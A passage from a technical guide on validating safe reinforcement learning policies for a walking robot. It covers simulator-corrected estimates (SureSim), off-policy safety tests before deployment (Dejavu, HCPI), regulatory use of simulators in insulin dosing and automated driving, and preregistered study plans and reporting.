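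The main reason to doubt that these results apply to safe reinforcement learning is how the policies were trained. Most of them learned from demonstrations on real robots, so they had no chance to exploit errors in the simulator. A policy that trains for 500 million steps in a simulator can learn to exploit them, as the robots that slid along walls did. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that exploits such an error or reaches new states.

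### SureSim: correcting simulated results with paired trials

SureSim, a method by Badithela and colleagues, uses a few physical trials to correct the average result of many simulated ones. It applies *prediction-powered inference*, a statistical technique that combines a few reliable measurements with many easily obtained predictions.

Let $Y_i$ be the result of physical trial $i$ and $F_i$ the simulated result from matched conditions. The researchers run $n$ such pairs and $N$ further simulated trials. In its simplest form, the estimate of the real mean is

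$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - F_i) \;+\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=n+1}^{n+N}F_j .$$

Suppose 10,000 simulated episodes of the walking robot have a mean cost of 12. In 60 paired trials, the mean is 19 on the physical robot and 13 in simulation. The simulator therefore underestimates the cost by 6 on average, so the estimate of the real mean cost is $12 + 6 = 18$. SureSim's main version also includes the simulated half of the pairs in the average over the 10,000 episodes.

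The estimate is unbiased even if the simulator is inaccurate, provided that the paired trials and the additional simulated trials draw their conditions from the same distribution. On average, the first term equals the real mean minus the simulated mean, and the second equals the simulated mean, so their sum is the real mean. If the additional trials have more slippery floors than the paired ones, the two simulated means can differ and no longer cancel.

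#### When simulation helps

An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. With abundant simulation, the second term has almost no sampling error, so the variance of $\hat\mu$ is the variance of $Y - F$ divided by $n$. If real and simulated results have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$ across paired trials, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) \approx \frac{\sigma^2 + \sigma^2 - 2\rho\sigma^2}{n} = \frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}.$$

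The average of the physical trials alone has a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. The combined estimate is more precise only if $2(1-\rho) < 1$, or $\rho > 0.5$. At a correlation of 0.8, the combined estimate needs 60% fewer physical trials for the same variance. At 0.2, it needs 60% more, so the team would do better to ignore the simulator.

The $\rho$ that SureSim needs is a correlation across individual trials of one policy, while most of the studies above correlate the average results of several policies. A simulator can rank policies almost perfectly and still fail to predict which trials of a given policy will go badly.

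The threshold of 0.5 applies because the formula gives the simulated results full weight. A smaller weight can make even a weak correlation useful. With the best weight and abundant simulation, the variance is $\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)/n$. But the researchers have to estimate that weight from few trials. Badithela and colleagues found that control variates, a method of this kind, could give intervals that missed the true mean too often.

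#### Results with 60 paired trials

Badithela and colleagues tested two policies that move objects with a robot arm. The first was a diffusion policy trained on 200 demonstrations of putting a tomato on a plate. The second was π0, a general-purpose policy that they trained further on seven objects. They used about 120 real objects, a simulated copy of each, and up to 2,100 additional simulated objects. Scores ranged from 0 for no grasp to 1 for complete success.

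| Test, with 60 paired trials | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated | Physical trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.72 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, without the hardest position | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

The variances alone would suggest savings of 48% and 35% in the first two tests. The actual savings are smaller because SureSim's confidence intervals have to be wider to be valid for any number of trials and any distribution of scores. For the diffusion policy, 700 extra simulations reduced the width of the 90% interval from 0.187 to 0.16. More simulation eventually stops narrowing the interval, because the uncertainty in the 60 paired differences remains.

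The extra objects were not a random sample from the same collection as the real ones. In the test with four starting positions, π0's simulated score averaged 0.820 on copies of the real objects but 0.772 on the extra ones. The combined estimate is therefore about 0.78, below the real trials' average of 0.825. A study of the walking robot can avoid this problem by drawing floors and poses for all its trials from one list.

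To raise the correlation, Badithela and colleagues also gave the policy the same random seed in simulation and in the physical trials, and averaged 20 simulated trials from slightly different positions for each real starting position. Neither step requires extra physical trials.

### Agreement on safety costs

Most of this evidence concerns how often robot arms succeed at a task, and it may not apply to safety costs. The walking robot could cross the room in every real and simulated trial but exceed its speed limit only in the real ones. Success rates would then agree perfectly while costs differed, so researchers have to measure agreement on cost separately.

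SPiDR's hardware experiments provide one such comparison: on both robots, the policies trained with plain domain randomization were false passes, while SPiDR's were not.

The Veo study looked for unsafe behaviour directly by editing images to add hazards, running a policy in the video simulator and then rebuilding some of the scenes with props for a physical robot. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it shut the lid on a pair of scissors. The physical robot repeated both mistakes. These examples show that a video simulator can reveal real hazards, but the study does not report what share of predicted violations were false alarms or what share of real violations the simulator missed.

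Physical trials of unsafe policies can also end early. Kadian and colleagues, for example, allowed at most 40 collisions per run to prevent damage to the robot. Leaving such trials out would make the policy look safer than it is and bias the simulator's measured accuracy up or down, so the written definition should state how to count them. Counting an emergency stop as a violation is the cautious choice.

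SureSim may save few trials for policies that are already safe. In the test where simulation did not help, π0's real score averaged 0.98, so there was little variation to predict. Similarly, if the walking robot stays within its budget in all 60 physical trials, the team cannot check whether the simulator predicts violations. The team then has only the upper bound on the violation rate from the physical trials, which is about 5%.

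A test of the simulator's safety predictions needs some policies or conditions that produce violations. For the walking robot, the team could include policies trained with budgets of 50 and 100 and test them in a harness on a padded floor. Six policies that pass in both simulation and physical trials are weak evidence about the simulator, since up to 39% of similar policies could still pass in simulation but fail physically.

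## Deciding whether a policy may run on the physical system

Suppose the walking robot already uses a slow policy that stays within its cost budget of 25, and researchers have trained a faster one with a simulated cost of 12. Measuring the new policy's real cost directly would mean letting a possibly unsafe policy control the robot, so the team needs an upper bound on that cost before the policy runs on the robot. The bound has to hold even if the simulator is badly wrong. SPiDR's bound does not meet this requirement because it assumes that the real robot behaves much like the average of the simulated ones.

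### Testing a new policy on the current policy's records

Tangri and Calliess's *Dejavu*, the method in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, gets this bound from records of the policy already in use. If the current policy chooses its actions partly at random, it sometimes does what the new policy, the *candidate*, would do more often. The records therefore contain evidence about the candidate. The test works as follows:

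1. Run the current policy on the physical robot for a batch of episodes, such as 32, and record every state, action and cost.
2. At each step, divide the probability that the candidate would have chosen the recorded action by the probability that the current policy had of choosing it. If the candidate lengthens its stride with a probability of 25% in some state and the current policy with 20%, the ratio for a longer stride is 1.25.
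3. Multiply the ratios of all the steps so far to get the weight $\rho_t$.
4. Cap the weights at $\rho_{\max}$, multiply each step's cost by its weight, and add up the results to get the episode's weighted cost:

$$X = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \min(\rho_t,\ \rho_{\max})\; c_t .$$

5. Calculate an upper bound on the mean of $X$. If it is within the budget, install the candidate. Otherwise collect another batch and try again, up to a fixed maximum.

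If the cap never takes effect, the mean of $X$ equals the candidate's real mean cost. This is importance sampling applied to the robot's actions instead of its disturbances. The calculation does not use the simulator's physics, so a poor simulator does not make the test more likely to pass an unsafe candidate. It does produce more candidates that fail the test or need a lot of data to pass it.

The upper bound comes from a *betting confidence sequence*, which resembles the bets described earlier for comparing two policies. Here the bet is that the candidate's cost is below the budget $d$. The stake starts at 1, and after each episode it becomes

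$$K_n = K_{n-1}\Big(1 + \lambda_n\,\frac{d - X_n}{w}\Big),$$

where $w$ is the largest possible weighted cost and $\lambda_n$ is a bet size chosen from earlier episodes only. As before, researchers can check the stake after every batch. If they install the candidate once the stake reaches 40, an unsafe candidate has at most a 1 in 40, or 2.5%, chance of passing. Repeating the calculation with other values in place of $d$ shows which costs the data rule out, and the lowest of these is the upper bound.

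### How much data the test needs

For the walking robot, an episode can cost up to 1,000. Tangri and Calliess cap the weights at 2.72, so the weighted cost can reach 2,718. Dejavu limits $\lambda$ to about 0.5 in this case, so an episode with a weighted cost of 15 raises the stake by only 0.19%, while one with a weighted cost of 525 lowers it by 9%. If $c$ is the candidate's real cost and $\alpha$ the permitted risk of error, the average number of episodes needed is at least

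$$2\ln\!\Big(\frac{1}{\alpha}\Big)\,\frac{w-d}{d-c}.$$

| Candidate's real cost | Episodes needed at a 2.5% risk | Walking time | Episodes needed at a 0.42% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 1.8 hours | 1,200 |
| 15 | 2,000 | 4.4 hours | 3,000 |
| 22 | 6,600 | 15 hours | 9,800 |
| 24 | 20,000 | 44 hours | 30,000 |

These are minimums, and more data is needed when the weighted costs vary widely. The test is practical for a candidate whose cost is well below the budget, but not for one that uses nearly all of it, as policies trained for reward tend to do. Training the candidate with a stricter simulated budget, such as 10, greatly reduces the data needed to pass if the simulator is roughly accurate.

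A t-test would need fewer episodes, but with weighted costs it can pass a candidate that exceeds the budget. Suppose a candidate's weighted cost is 10 in 99% of episodes and 2,000 in the rest. Its mean is 29.9, which is above the budget. There is a 37% chance that every episode in a sample of 100 costs 10, in which case the t-test's upper bound is 10 and the candidate passes. After the same 100 episodes, Dejavu's stake would have grown to 1.3, which is too little for the candidate to pass.

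The test also requires more data when the candidate differs greatly from the current policy, because the weights then vary more. Dejavu's training procedure therefore penalises candidates for moving away from the current policy. A team that wants to raise walking speed from 1.5 to 2.2 metres per second would probably have to go through several intermediate policies and test each one.

Other methods can avoid some of this variation. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) combines the weights with a model's predictions. On Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak car must build up momentum to climb a hill, this produced larger improvements than importance sampling alone, which could not accept candidates too different from the current policy. But its safety check subtracts a multiple of the standard error, which gives no exact guarantee. Tangri and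 Calliess considered a similar estimator and rejected it because it triples the range of possible values, so every test would have to allow for larger extremes.

### Dividing the error across successive policies

A robot in long-term use may receive many new policies, and the risks of error add up over their tests, as they do in a study with many comparisons. Dejavu therefore fixes a total risk $\alpha$ for the robot's whole working life and divides it among the tests. In the basic division, test number $k$ gets

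$$\alpha_k = \frac{\alpha}{k(k+1)} .$$

For a total permitted risk of 0.05, the tests get 0.025, 0.0083, 0.0042, 0.0025 and so on. These shares never add up to more than 0.05, however many tests there are. Later tests are stricter, but the number of episodes they need grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the permitted risk. The tenth test gets 0.00045, which is 1/55 of the first test's share, and needs about twice as many episodes for the same candidate.

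Dejavu improves on this division of the risk in two ways. The team can reuse the records from a failed candidate's test for the next candidate, and collects more only if those are not enough. After a candidate passes, its share of the risk can go to the next test, because a safe candidate cannot be a false pass, and if the candidate is unsafe, the team has already made the one error that the total covers.

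Dejavu also has to hold back part of each share in case the first candidate fails, and it fixes these amounts before collecting the records. With a total of 0.05, if every candidate passes, the tests get 0.0125, 0.018, 0.021 and so on, approaching 0.032. The first test is stricter than in the basic division, but every later one is more lenient. If the first candidate fails, the second gets 0.00625.

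### Results on three benchmarks

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three tasks with 20 training runs each. In every case, the "physical" system was a second simulator whose settings made unsafe behaviour more likely than in the training simulator. The tests used a discount factor of 0.99 for costs.

| Task | What adds cost | Main difference in the second simulator | Steps of data used, on average | Weight left after capping |
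|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVelocity | Speed above 3.21 m/s | Motor gain 10–30% higher | 9.57 million | 80% |
| PointGoal | Entering hazard zones | Motor gain 10–30% higher, actions delayed by one step | 8.65 million | 92% |
| IcyLake, a small grid | Stepping on icy tiles | Moves succeed 30–40% of the time instead of 50% | 0.80 million | 98% |

The total permitted risk was 10%, including 2.5 percentage points for the chance that the first policy was unsafe. Dejavu met this requirement on all three tasks. It also earned more reward than the other two methods that stayed safe, SPiDR and high-confidence policy improvement (HCPI). CPO, which learned directly in the second simulator, earned the most reward but often installed policies that exceeded the cost limit.

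SPiDR trained without any data from the second simulator, but Tangri and Calliess chose its penalty weight using trials there. They tried four or five weights per task, with three runs for each weight, and left these trials out of their data counts. Dejavu's settings came from a separate small task and stayed the same, so the comparison supports the claim that Dejavu needs less tuning for each new system.

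The evidence for the 10% guarantee itself is weaker. Even if none of the 20 runs on a task had ever installed an unsafe policy, the true rate could be as high as 14%. The amount of data is also a practical obstacle, because 9.57 million steps at the walking robot's 0.008 seconds per step would take 21 hours of continuous walking, plus time to reset the robot after each episode.

### When the guarantee holds

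Dejavu's guarantee depends on the current policy, the weights, the choice of candidates and the physical conditions, but not on the simulator.

**A known safe policy.** Somebody has to run the first policy before anyone knows that it is safe. In the two robot tasks, Tangri and Calliess checked the first policy on 256 episodes that it generated. For the walking robot, the team could start with a very slow gait and a harness. The current policy must also choose its actions at random, with known probabilities. A deterministic controller never tries the actions that a different candidate would take, so its records contain no data on their cost. The candidate must keep sampling its actions after it is installed because the test evaluated it that way.

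**Bounded weights.** The proof assumes that the weights never exceed the cap. When they do, capping lowers the estimated cost, which makes a candidate look safer than it is. Even small differences between policies can push weights over the cap. If the ratio at each step typically differs from 1 by 4.5%, then by step 1,000 about 8% of episodes exceed a cap of 2.72, and capping removes about 29% of the total weight.

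The last column of the table shows that the assumption did not fully hold in the experiments. On HalfCheetahVelocity, capping removed 20% of the weight on average. If it removed the same share from safe and unsafe steps, a candidate with a true cost of 5, the limit, would appear to have a cost of 4. The error would be larger if capping removed weight mainly from unsafe steps. The policies stayed safe in these tests, but strictly speaking the theorem does not explain why. Researchers who use Dejavu should report the remaining weight for every test and distrust a pass if that weight is well below 100%.

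Researchers may not test a candidate policy on the current policy's records if they used those records to train or select the candidate. This rules out tuning the simulator's friction to match the records and then testing the next candidate on them. It also rules out training a more cautious candidate because the last one failed, then testing it on the same records. The team can avoid both problems by fixing the order of candidates in advance, for example with simulated budgets of 20, 15 and 10, and by keeping the paired trials used for calibration separate from the test records.

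The episodes must be independent, and the robot and its surroundings must stay the same. Records from a robot with new gears on a dry floor do not show the candidate policy's cost with worn gears on a wet floor. Tangri and Calliess leave systems that change over time, or that run continuously without resets, for future work.

Whether the test uses discounted or undiscounted costs matters as much as these assumptions. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first 300 of 1,000 steps carry 95% of the weight. A policy that walks slowly for 500 steps and then speeds for 500 has a total cost of 500 but a discounted cost of 0.65, which is below the limit of 5 in the HalfCheetah task. For the walking robot, the test should therefore use undiscounted costs, as the calculations above do, although capping is then most harmful for late steps. With either type of cost, the test limits only the average cost,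 not the CVaR.

### Comparison with high-confidence policy improvement

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (HCPI; Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) proposed the test that Dejavu builds on. HCPI also reweights records of earlier policies, but it bounds return instead of cost. It uses a fifth of the records to find a candidate and the rest to check, at a confidence level such as 95%, that the candidate's expected return is above a chosen minimum. Keeping the two sets apart serves the same purpose as Dejavu's rule about the choice of candidates. Dejavu trains its candidates in a simulator, so it can use all the records for the test.

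Thomas and colleagues compared three ways of calculating the bound. The exact one, which makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, needed 900 episodes to find an improvement on Mountain Car, or 400 with a more careful search for candidates. A bootstrap version sometimes needed only 50. All versions made errors in fewer than 0.6% of cases on that task, although the method allowed 5%.

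That record may not hold for costs. Weighted returns are usually moderate and occasionally very high, which makes a t-test's lower bound too cautious. Checking a cost limit requires an upper bound, which the same distribution makes too optimistic, as in the example with 100 episodes. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses a t-test to get an upper bound when testing policies for constrained tasks, so the test's error rate needs checking wherever the weights vary widely.

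HCPI's guarantee covers one test at a time. The original paper bounded the risk over $k$ tests at twice the risk of one, but *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to $k$ times. At 5% per test, the bound reaches 100% after 20 tests and no longer guarantees anything. HCPI also fixes the amount of data for each test in advance, whereas Dejavu can stop as soon as a candidate passes.

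In Tangri and Calliess's experiments, HCPI used about as much data as Dejavu but hardly improved on the starting policy. They ran HCPI with its exact bound, the most cautious of its three. The bootstrap version would probably have accepted more candidate policies, but with a weaker guarantee.

### Simulated patients in place of animal trials

Regulators make a similar decision about whether a new controller may act on people. An *artificial pancreas* measures the blood sugar of a person with type 1 diabetes and adjusts an insulin pump. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar, so developers used to test controllers on animals first.

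In January 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova as a substitute for animal trials of certain insulin treatments, including automatic controllers. According to slides by Cobelli (2022), one of its developers, human trials were approved on simulation evidence alone in Virginia in April 2008 and in Padova that May. The University of Virginia reported that skipping animal trials cut development from several years to six months.

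The simulator contains 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, 2009) explains that the simulator also models the errors of particular glucose sensors and how particular pumps deliver insulin. A controller therefore has to cope with flawed readings. The developers compared the simulated patients' blood sugar after meals with that of real patients.

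The FDA accepted simulation only as a replacement for the animal stage, and human trials still followed. *The university of Virginia/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator matches the glucose traces* (2014) reports that hypoglycaemia under automatic control was much more frequent in those trials than in the 2008 simulator. One possible cause is that the model came from data on 204 healthy people, as Visentin notes in a doctoral thesis. The developers updated the simulator in 2013, and the 2014 study found that the new version matched the results of a clinical trial.

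Researchers also use versions of this simulator to train insulin controllers by reinforcement learning. FDA acceptance gives such a study only limited support. In the 2008 version, for example, a policy could learn to give too much insulin while staying within its hypoglycaemia budget. Researchers should therefore name the version they used. Training in the 2008 version and testing in the updated one would make a good sim-to-sim test, because the two differ partly by an error that clinical trials revealed.

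### Virtual tests of automated vehicles

Under the European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, approval tests for automated driving can combine simulation, test tracks and public roads, but they "may not be based solely on computer simulations". The approval authority must carry out or witness a minimum set of tests, where they apply to the vehicle's intended use. These include keeping to a lane for at least five minutes and avoiding a pedestrian who crosses the road.

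The authority also reviews the manufacturer's software and other test tools, and an assessment of their credibility. The report compares the result of each physical test with the manufacturer's documents. The authority chooses the combinations of speed, road curvature and other test conditions, so the manufacturer cannot select only those that the vehicle handles well. The manufacturer must also show that the vehicle would drive safely in untested conditions that it could meet.

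*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added requirements for vehicles that park themselves and made it possible to approve them in unlimited numbers. It did not change the rule against relying only on simulation.

The United Nations' forum for vehicle rules adopted worldwide requirements for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026. It issued them as a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation with the same technical content, so that countries with different approval systems can use them. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must support their safety claims with simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and that virtual test tools must meet strict credibility criteria. An amendment listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) requires manufacturers to document the scope of each set of simulation tools and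 identify its limitations.

The UN rules depend less on fixed pass marks than the EU's minimum set of tests does. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) says they rely more on audited safety management, monitoring after release, and a *safety case*, which is a documented argument that the vehicle is safe enough. Monitoring matters for simulation because it can reveal errors that earlier tests missed, as the clinical trials did for the diabetes simulator. The weakness is that the outcome depends heavily on how strictly each authority judges the safety case. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* covers ways to assess the credibility of simulations, which may make those judgments more consistent.

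Reports differ on when the UN rules for self-driving cars take effect. UN News wrote in June 2026 that they would take effect in roughly a month, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. Manufacturers should check the date for the country and regulation that apply to them.

### Writing down what the simulator is for

Regulators in both fields assess a simulator for a stated use, compare it with physical data and expect its limits to be known. The table applies these three requirements to the walking robot.

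| Demand | Insulin dosing | Automated driving | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated use | Replaces animal trials of certain insulin treatments | Supplies part of the evidence for approval | Predicts speeding on level indoor floors at 1.5 to 2.4 m/s |
| Validation data | Patients' blood sugar after meals and in clinical trials | Track tests, road tests and monitoring | 60 paired trials that include some violations |
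| Known limits | Too little hypoglycaemia in the 2008 version | Documented for each set of tools under the UN rules | No soft floors, worn gears or overheated motors |

A team can fill in the last column before it trains the final policies. If the robot will later walk on carpet, the entry under "stated use" shows that the existing evidence does not cover that surface. The team needs paired trials on carpet before relying on the simulator there, and Dejavu needs new records of the current policy on carpet.

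## Writing the study plan and reporting the results

Many choices in a simulation study can change its conclusion, so researchers should write them down before the final runs. The following plan is for a team that has a new algorithm for the walking robot, a physical robot to test it on, and 220 hours on a one-GPU machine.

### A complete plan for the walking robot

| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| Main claim | With a limit of 2.34 m/s, the new algorithm's mean cost is below 25 and it loses less than 150 points of return compared with PPO-Lagrangian |
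| Primary safety measure | Mean cost per 1,000-step episode, averaged over runs |
| Other measures | CVaR of the worst 10% of episodes, violation rate, falls, distance walked |
| Environments | Walker2d in CRAX at 2.34 m/s, then at 1.76 and 1.17 m/s with the same settings. Training varies friction and delay within the ranges measured on the robot |
| Main baseline | PPO-Lagrangian |
| Other trained baselines | PID variant, PPO with a fixed penalty, ordinary PPO, SPiDR, the new algorithm without its safety component |
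| Untrained baselines | A hand-designed gait, standing still |
| Tuning | 20 configurations per algorithm, three seeds each |
| Final runs | 21 per algorithm, from new seeds that all the algorithms share |
| Test episodes | 1,000 for the last policy of each run |
| Main analysis | Joint test of cost and return, paired by seed |
| Altered simulators | 300 random combinations of friction, delay and torso mass, plus a second physics engine |
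| Physical trials | Four policies, each from the same 60 starting conditions |

The joint test determines the number of runs. With the means and standard deviations from the earlier example, 21 runs give the cost test about 90% power and the return test about 95%. If the tests are independent, both succeed about 86% of the time.

The team has to set the episode length itself, because Tomilin and colleagues use 2,000 steps for speed-limit tasks. A policy that runs fast and then falls could still pass the cost test, but it would fail the return test because it also stops earning reward when it falls.

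An algorithm may fail the joint test only because the evidence is too weak. The result counts against the algorithm if the *lower* bound on its mean cost is above 25, or if the *upper* bound on the difference in return is below −150. If the version without the safety component passes the same joint test, the study provides no evidence that the component is needed.

For the physical trials, the team picks the new algorithm's policy with the lowest CVaR across the altered simulators and retests it on new episodes. The team does not run the policy on the robot if its mean cost exceeds 25 in any altered condition within the measured ranges. The team picks one PPO-Lagrangian policy in the same way and trains two more with budgets of 50 and 100, so that the trials include some violations. The robot is in a harness for all trials. The 240 trials take 24 hours at six minutes each, which is roughly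 the pace of Kadian and colleagues' navigation tests.

The claim about hardware is that the chosen policy's real mean cost is below 25. If the standard deviation between episodes is 20, the average over 60 trials must be below 20.7 to support this claim.

### Dividing the compute

The table assumes that 500 million training steps take 25 minutes, which the pilot runs will confirm or correct.

| Stage | Work | Hours |
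|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 12 full runs | 5 |
| Tuning | 7 algorithms × 20 configurations × 3 seeds, 300 million steps each | 105 |
| Final runs | 7 algorithms × 21 runs, 500 million steps each | 61 |
| Lower speed limits | 2 algorithms × 2 limits × 10 runs | 17 |
| Extra policies for the physical trials | 2 runs | 1 |
| Altered simulators | 147 policies × 300 conditions × 100 episodes, plus the second engine | 8 |
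| Reserve | Wider tuning ranges, repeated runs | 23 |

The 147,000 ordinary test episodes take about seven minutes, and the 300 altered conditions take less than four hours. The remaining four hours are enough to run about 1,000 episodes per policy in the second engine, even at only 10,000 steps per second.

Tuning takes almost half the budget. Stopping the tuning runs at 300 million steps, as Tomilin and colleagues did when they varied general settings, saves 70 hours, but it could reject a configuration that learns slowly and would finish best. The team can check for this by using seven hours of the reserve to continue the two best configurations of each algorithm to 500 million steps.

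If the tuning runs suggest that the standard deviation of mean cost is 8 instead of 6, the cost test needs about 36 runs for 90% power. Only the two algorithms in the joint test need the 15 extra runs, which take 12.5 hours.

With half the budget, the team should drop algorithms before it drops runs, because fewer runs would weaken the joint test. Keeping only PPO-Lagrangian, the fixed penalty and the new algorithm reduces tuning to 45 hours and the final runs to 26 hours, but the study could then no longer test whether the safety component is necessary.

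### Decisions to make before the final runs

Researchers who choose an analysis after seeing the results can often find one that favours their method. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, the new method had a catastrophe rate of 8.0% on the FormulaOne track, while PPO-Lagrangian had a rate of 2.5% with one group of settings and 18.3% with another. The new method therefore looks harmful or helpful depending on the baseline, and the paper draws no conclusion about safety from the comparison. In another comparison, the p-value depended on the averaging period. The difference in cost was 24.2 when averaged over the last ten rounds of training ($p = 0.034$) and 23.3 in the final round alone ($p = 0.13$).

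Under the walking study's stopping rule, the team fixes the number of runs after tuning, at 21 or 36, and analyses the results only when all of them have finished. A team that wants to be able to stop early has to choose AdaStop from the start.

The plan also needs a rule for runs that go wrong. If a machine fault or a time limit ends a run, the team repeats it from the same seed and uses the new result, whatever it is. If the training itself diverges, for example when the network's weights grow without limit, the team keeps the run in the analysis and puts its last saved policy through the usual tests, because divergence is part of how the algorithm behaves.

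Patterson and colleagues note that animal researchers often exclude poor performers because they know of genes that cause poor performance on particular tasks. Reinforcement learning researchers have no comparable knowledge to justify dropping a bad run.

Two unfinished runs in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* show why these rules matter. One stopped after 39 of 50 rounds and had saved only its untrained starting policy. Including its last recorded cost raises its group's mean from 37.6 to 40.7, and the paper gives both figures. The other run, in a different group, completed only two rounds, but its result is one of the three in that group's average. Saving policies regularly would have preserved a partly trained policy from the first run, and a rule for unfinished runs would have settled how to handle the second.

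Only the joint test and the hardware claim are confirmatory in this plan. The comparisons at the lower speed limits, against the other baselines and on CVaR are exploratory, so the team reports them with intervals but draws no confirmatory conclusions from them.

Automated research makes such rules more important, because faster experiments give more chances to find a lucky result. The AI research agent in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) therefore reruns its best configurations with new random seeds and reports the average of those reruns as its main result.

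### Preregistration and its critics

Preregistration puts a dated plan on record before the experiments begin. As *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) describes it, researchers register their hypotheses, design and analysis, follow the plan as closely as they can, and report any departures. Readers can then distinguish predictions from explanations made after the results were known. *Reproducibility* (2025) reports that AI conferences and journals do not require preregistration and argues that they should.

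Preregistration doesn't forbid exploration, though one objection to it is that important discoveries often come from unplanned work. A participant in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) supported preregistration but doubted that it would have suited an earlier analysis that led to insights about language models' architecture. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends presenting results without a registered plan as exploratory or preliminary. Patterson and colleagues similarly separate scientific studies, which test hypotheses, from demonstrations of what a system can do.

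Researchers may also fear that a competitor will copy a public plan. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) notes that one registry keeps plans private for up to four years and another does so indefinitely. The complaint that preregistration takes time is fairer. *Reproducibility* cites evidence that it can add stress and lengthen projects, although researchers who have used it recommend it overall. Preregistering the walking study adds little work because the team needs a written plan anyway.

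A team running simulations could finish all the runs in nine days, look at the results and only then register the plan, a problem that is rare in clinical trials. To rule this out, the team can state in the plan that it will derive the final seeds from a public lottery draw held after registration. It may still know roughly what to expect from earlier runs, but it can't pick seeds that favour its method.

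Registration also does not help disappointing results get published. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) discusses registered reports as a remedy. Reviewers of a registered report judge the protocol before any results exist, and they could also catch a weak baseline, which registration alone would not correct. A workshop at the NeurIPS machine learning conference adopted this model in 2020.

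### What readers need to check the result

For the walking study, the team should publish:

- A row for every test episode, with the algorithm, training seed, episode seed, return, cost, length, distance and whether the robot fell. The 147,000 rows take up only about ten megabytes, and readers can use them to apply their own safety threshold.
- A row for every training run, including pilot, tuning, interrupted and diverged runs.
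- All settings for all algorithms, the range of values tried and the rule for choosing among them.
- The code, the saved policies, the GPU model and the exact versions of the simulator and other software.
- The compute used at each stage, including failed runs.
- The registered plan and every departure from it.

Some recent papers come close to this. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) lists its seeds and archives 584 files of training records and saved policies. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* reports 4,222 GPU-hours of training, including 265 on interrupted or restarted runs and eight on pilots.

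Published code also lets readers look for errors that change the experiment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a program that accidentally rescales the cost along with the reward. A budget of 25 would then no longer mean 25 unsafe steps.

Older audits found large gaps in reporting. *Improving Reproducible Deep Learning Workflows with DeepDIVA* (2019) reproduces figures from a talk about 50 reinforcement learning papers at major conferences. Of these papers, 90% gave all the settings for their own algorithm, but only 60% did so for the baselines. Code was available for 55% of the papers, while 20% explained how they chose the settings and 5% tested for statistical significance. Colas and colleagues describe another review in which every paper used five seeds or fewer.

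These figures may understate current practice. *Open RL Benchmark* (2024) reports that NeurIPS has asked for a reproducibility checklist since 2019, but warns that researchers often stop maintaining their code after publication. A checklist reproduced in *Automated Reproducibility Has a Problem Statement Problem* (2026) covers tuning ranges, the selection rule and the number of runs. A checklist records what authors say they provide, so it is weaker evidence than an audit of the papers.

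The main results could fit into a table like this one, which uses invented numbers. Brackets contain 95% intervals.

| Result | New algorithm | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| Runs analysed (repeated after a fault, diverged) | 21 (1, 0) | 21 (0, 1) |
| Mean cost | 21.0 [18.3, 23.7] | 23.0 [20.7, 25.3] |
| One-sided upper bound on mean cost | 23.3, passes | – |
| Runs with mean cost above 25 | 5 | 7 |
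| Violation rate | 38% | 42% |
| CVaR, worst 10%, average over runs | 57 [50, 64] | 60 [52, 68] |
| Episodes ending in a fall | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Return on the original reward | 2,910 [2,819, 3,001] | 2,950 [2,859, 3,041] |
| Paired difference in return | −40 [−108, 28] | – |
| One-sided lower bound on the difference | −96, passes | – |
| Distance walked | 16.5 m | 16.8 m |
| Altered conditions with mean cost within 25 | 64% | 51% |
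| Chosen policy: predicted and measured physical cost | 11 and 15 | 12 and 19 |
| Hours for tuning and final runs | 24 | 24 |

The invented algorithm passes the joint test, but five of its 21 policies exceed the budget, and its worst episodes have costs more than twice the budget.

### Why the same seed can give different results

A seed fixes the random numbers in a run but not the order in which a GPU adds numbers. Computers round after every addition, so the order can change the result. With three significant digits, $(1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004$ rounds to 1.00 after each step, while $1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004)$ gives 1.01.

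A GPU splits a long sum among many processors. If each adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, the order of addition, and therefore the rounding, can vary from run to run. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) lists another cause of variation between runs: software that automatically selects one of several algorithms for the same calculation. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that two GPU models may also use different programs for the same matrix multiplication, so their results can differ even if each model's results are repeatable.

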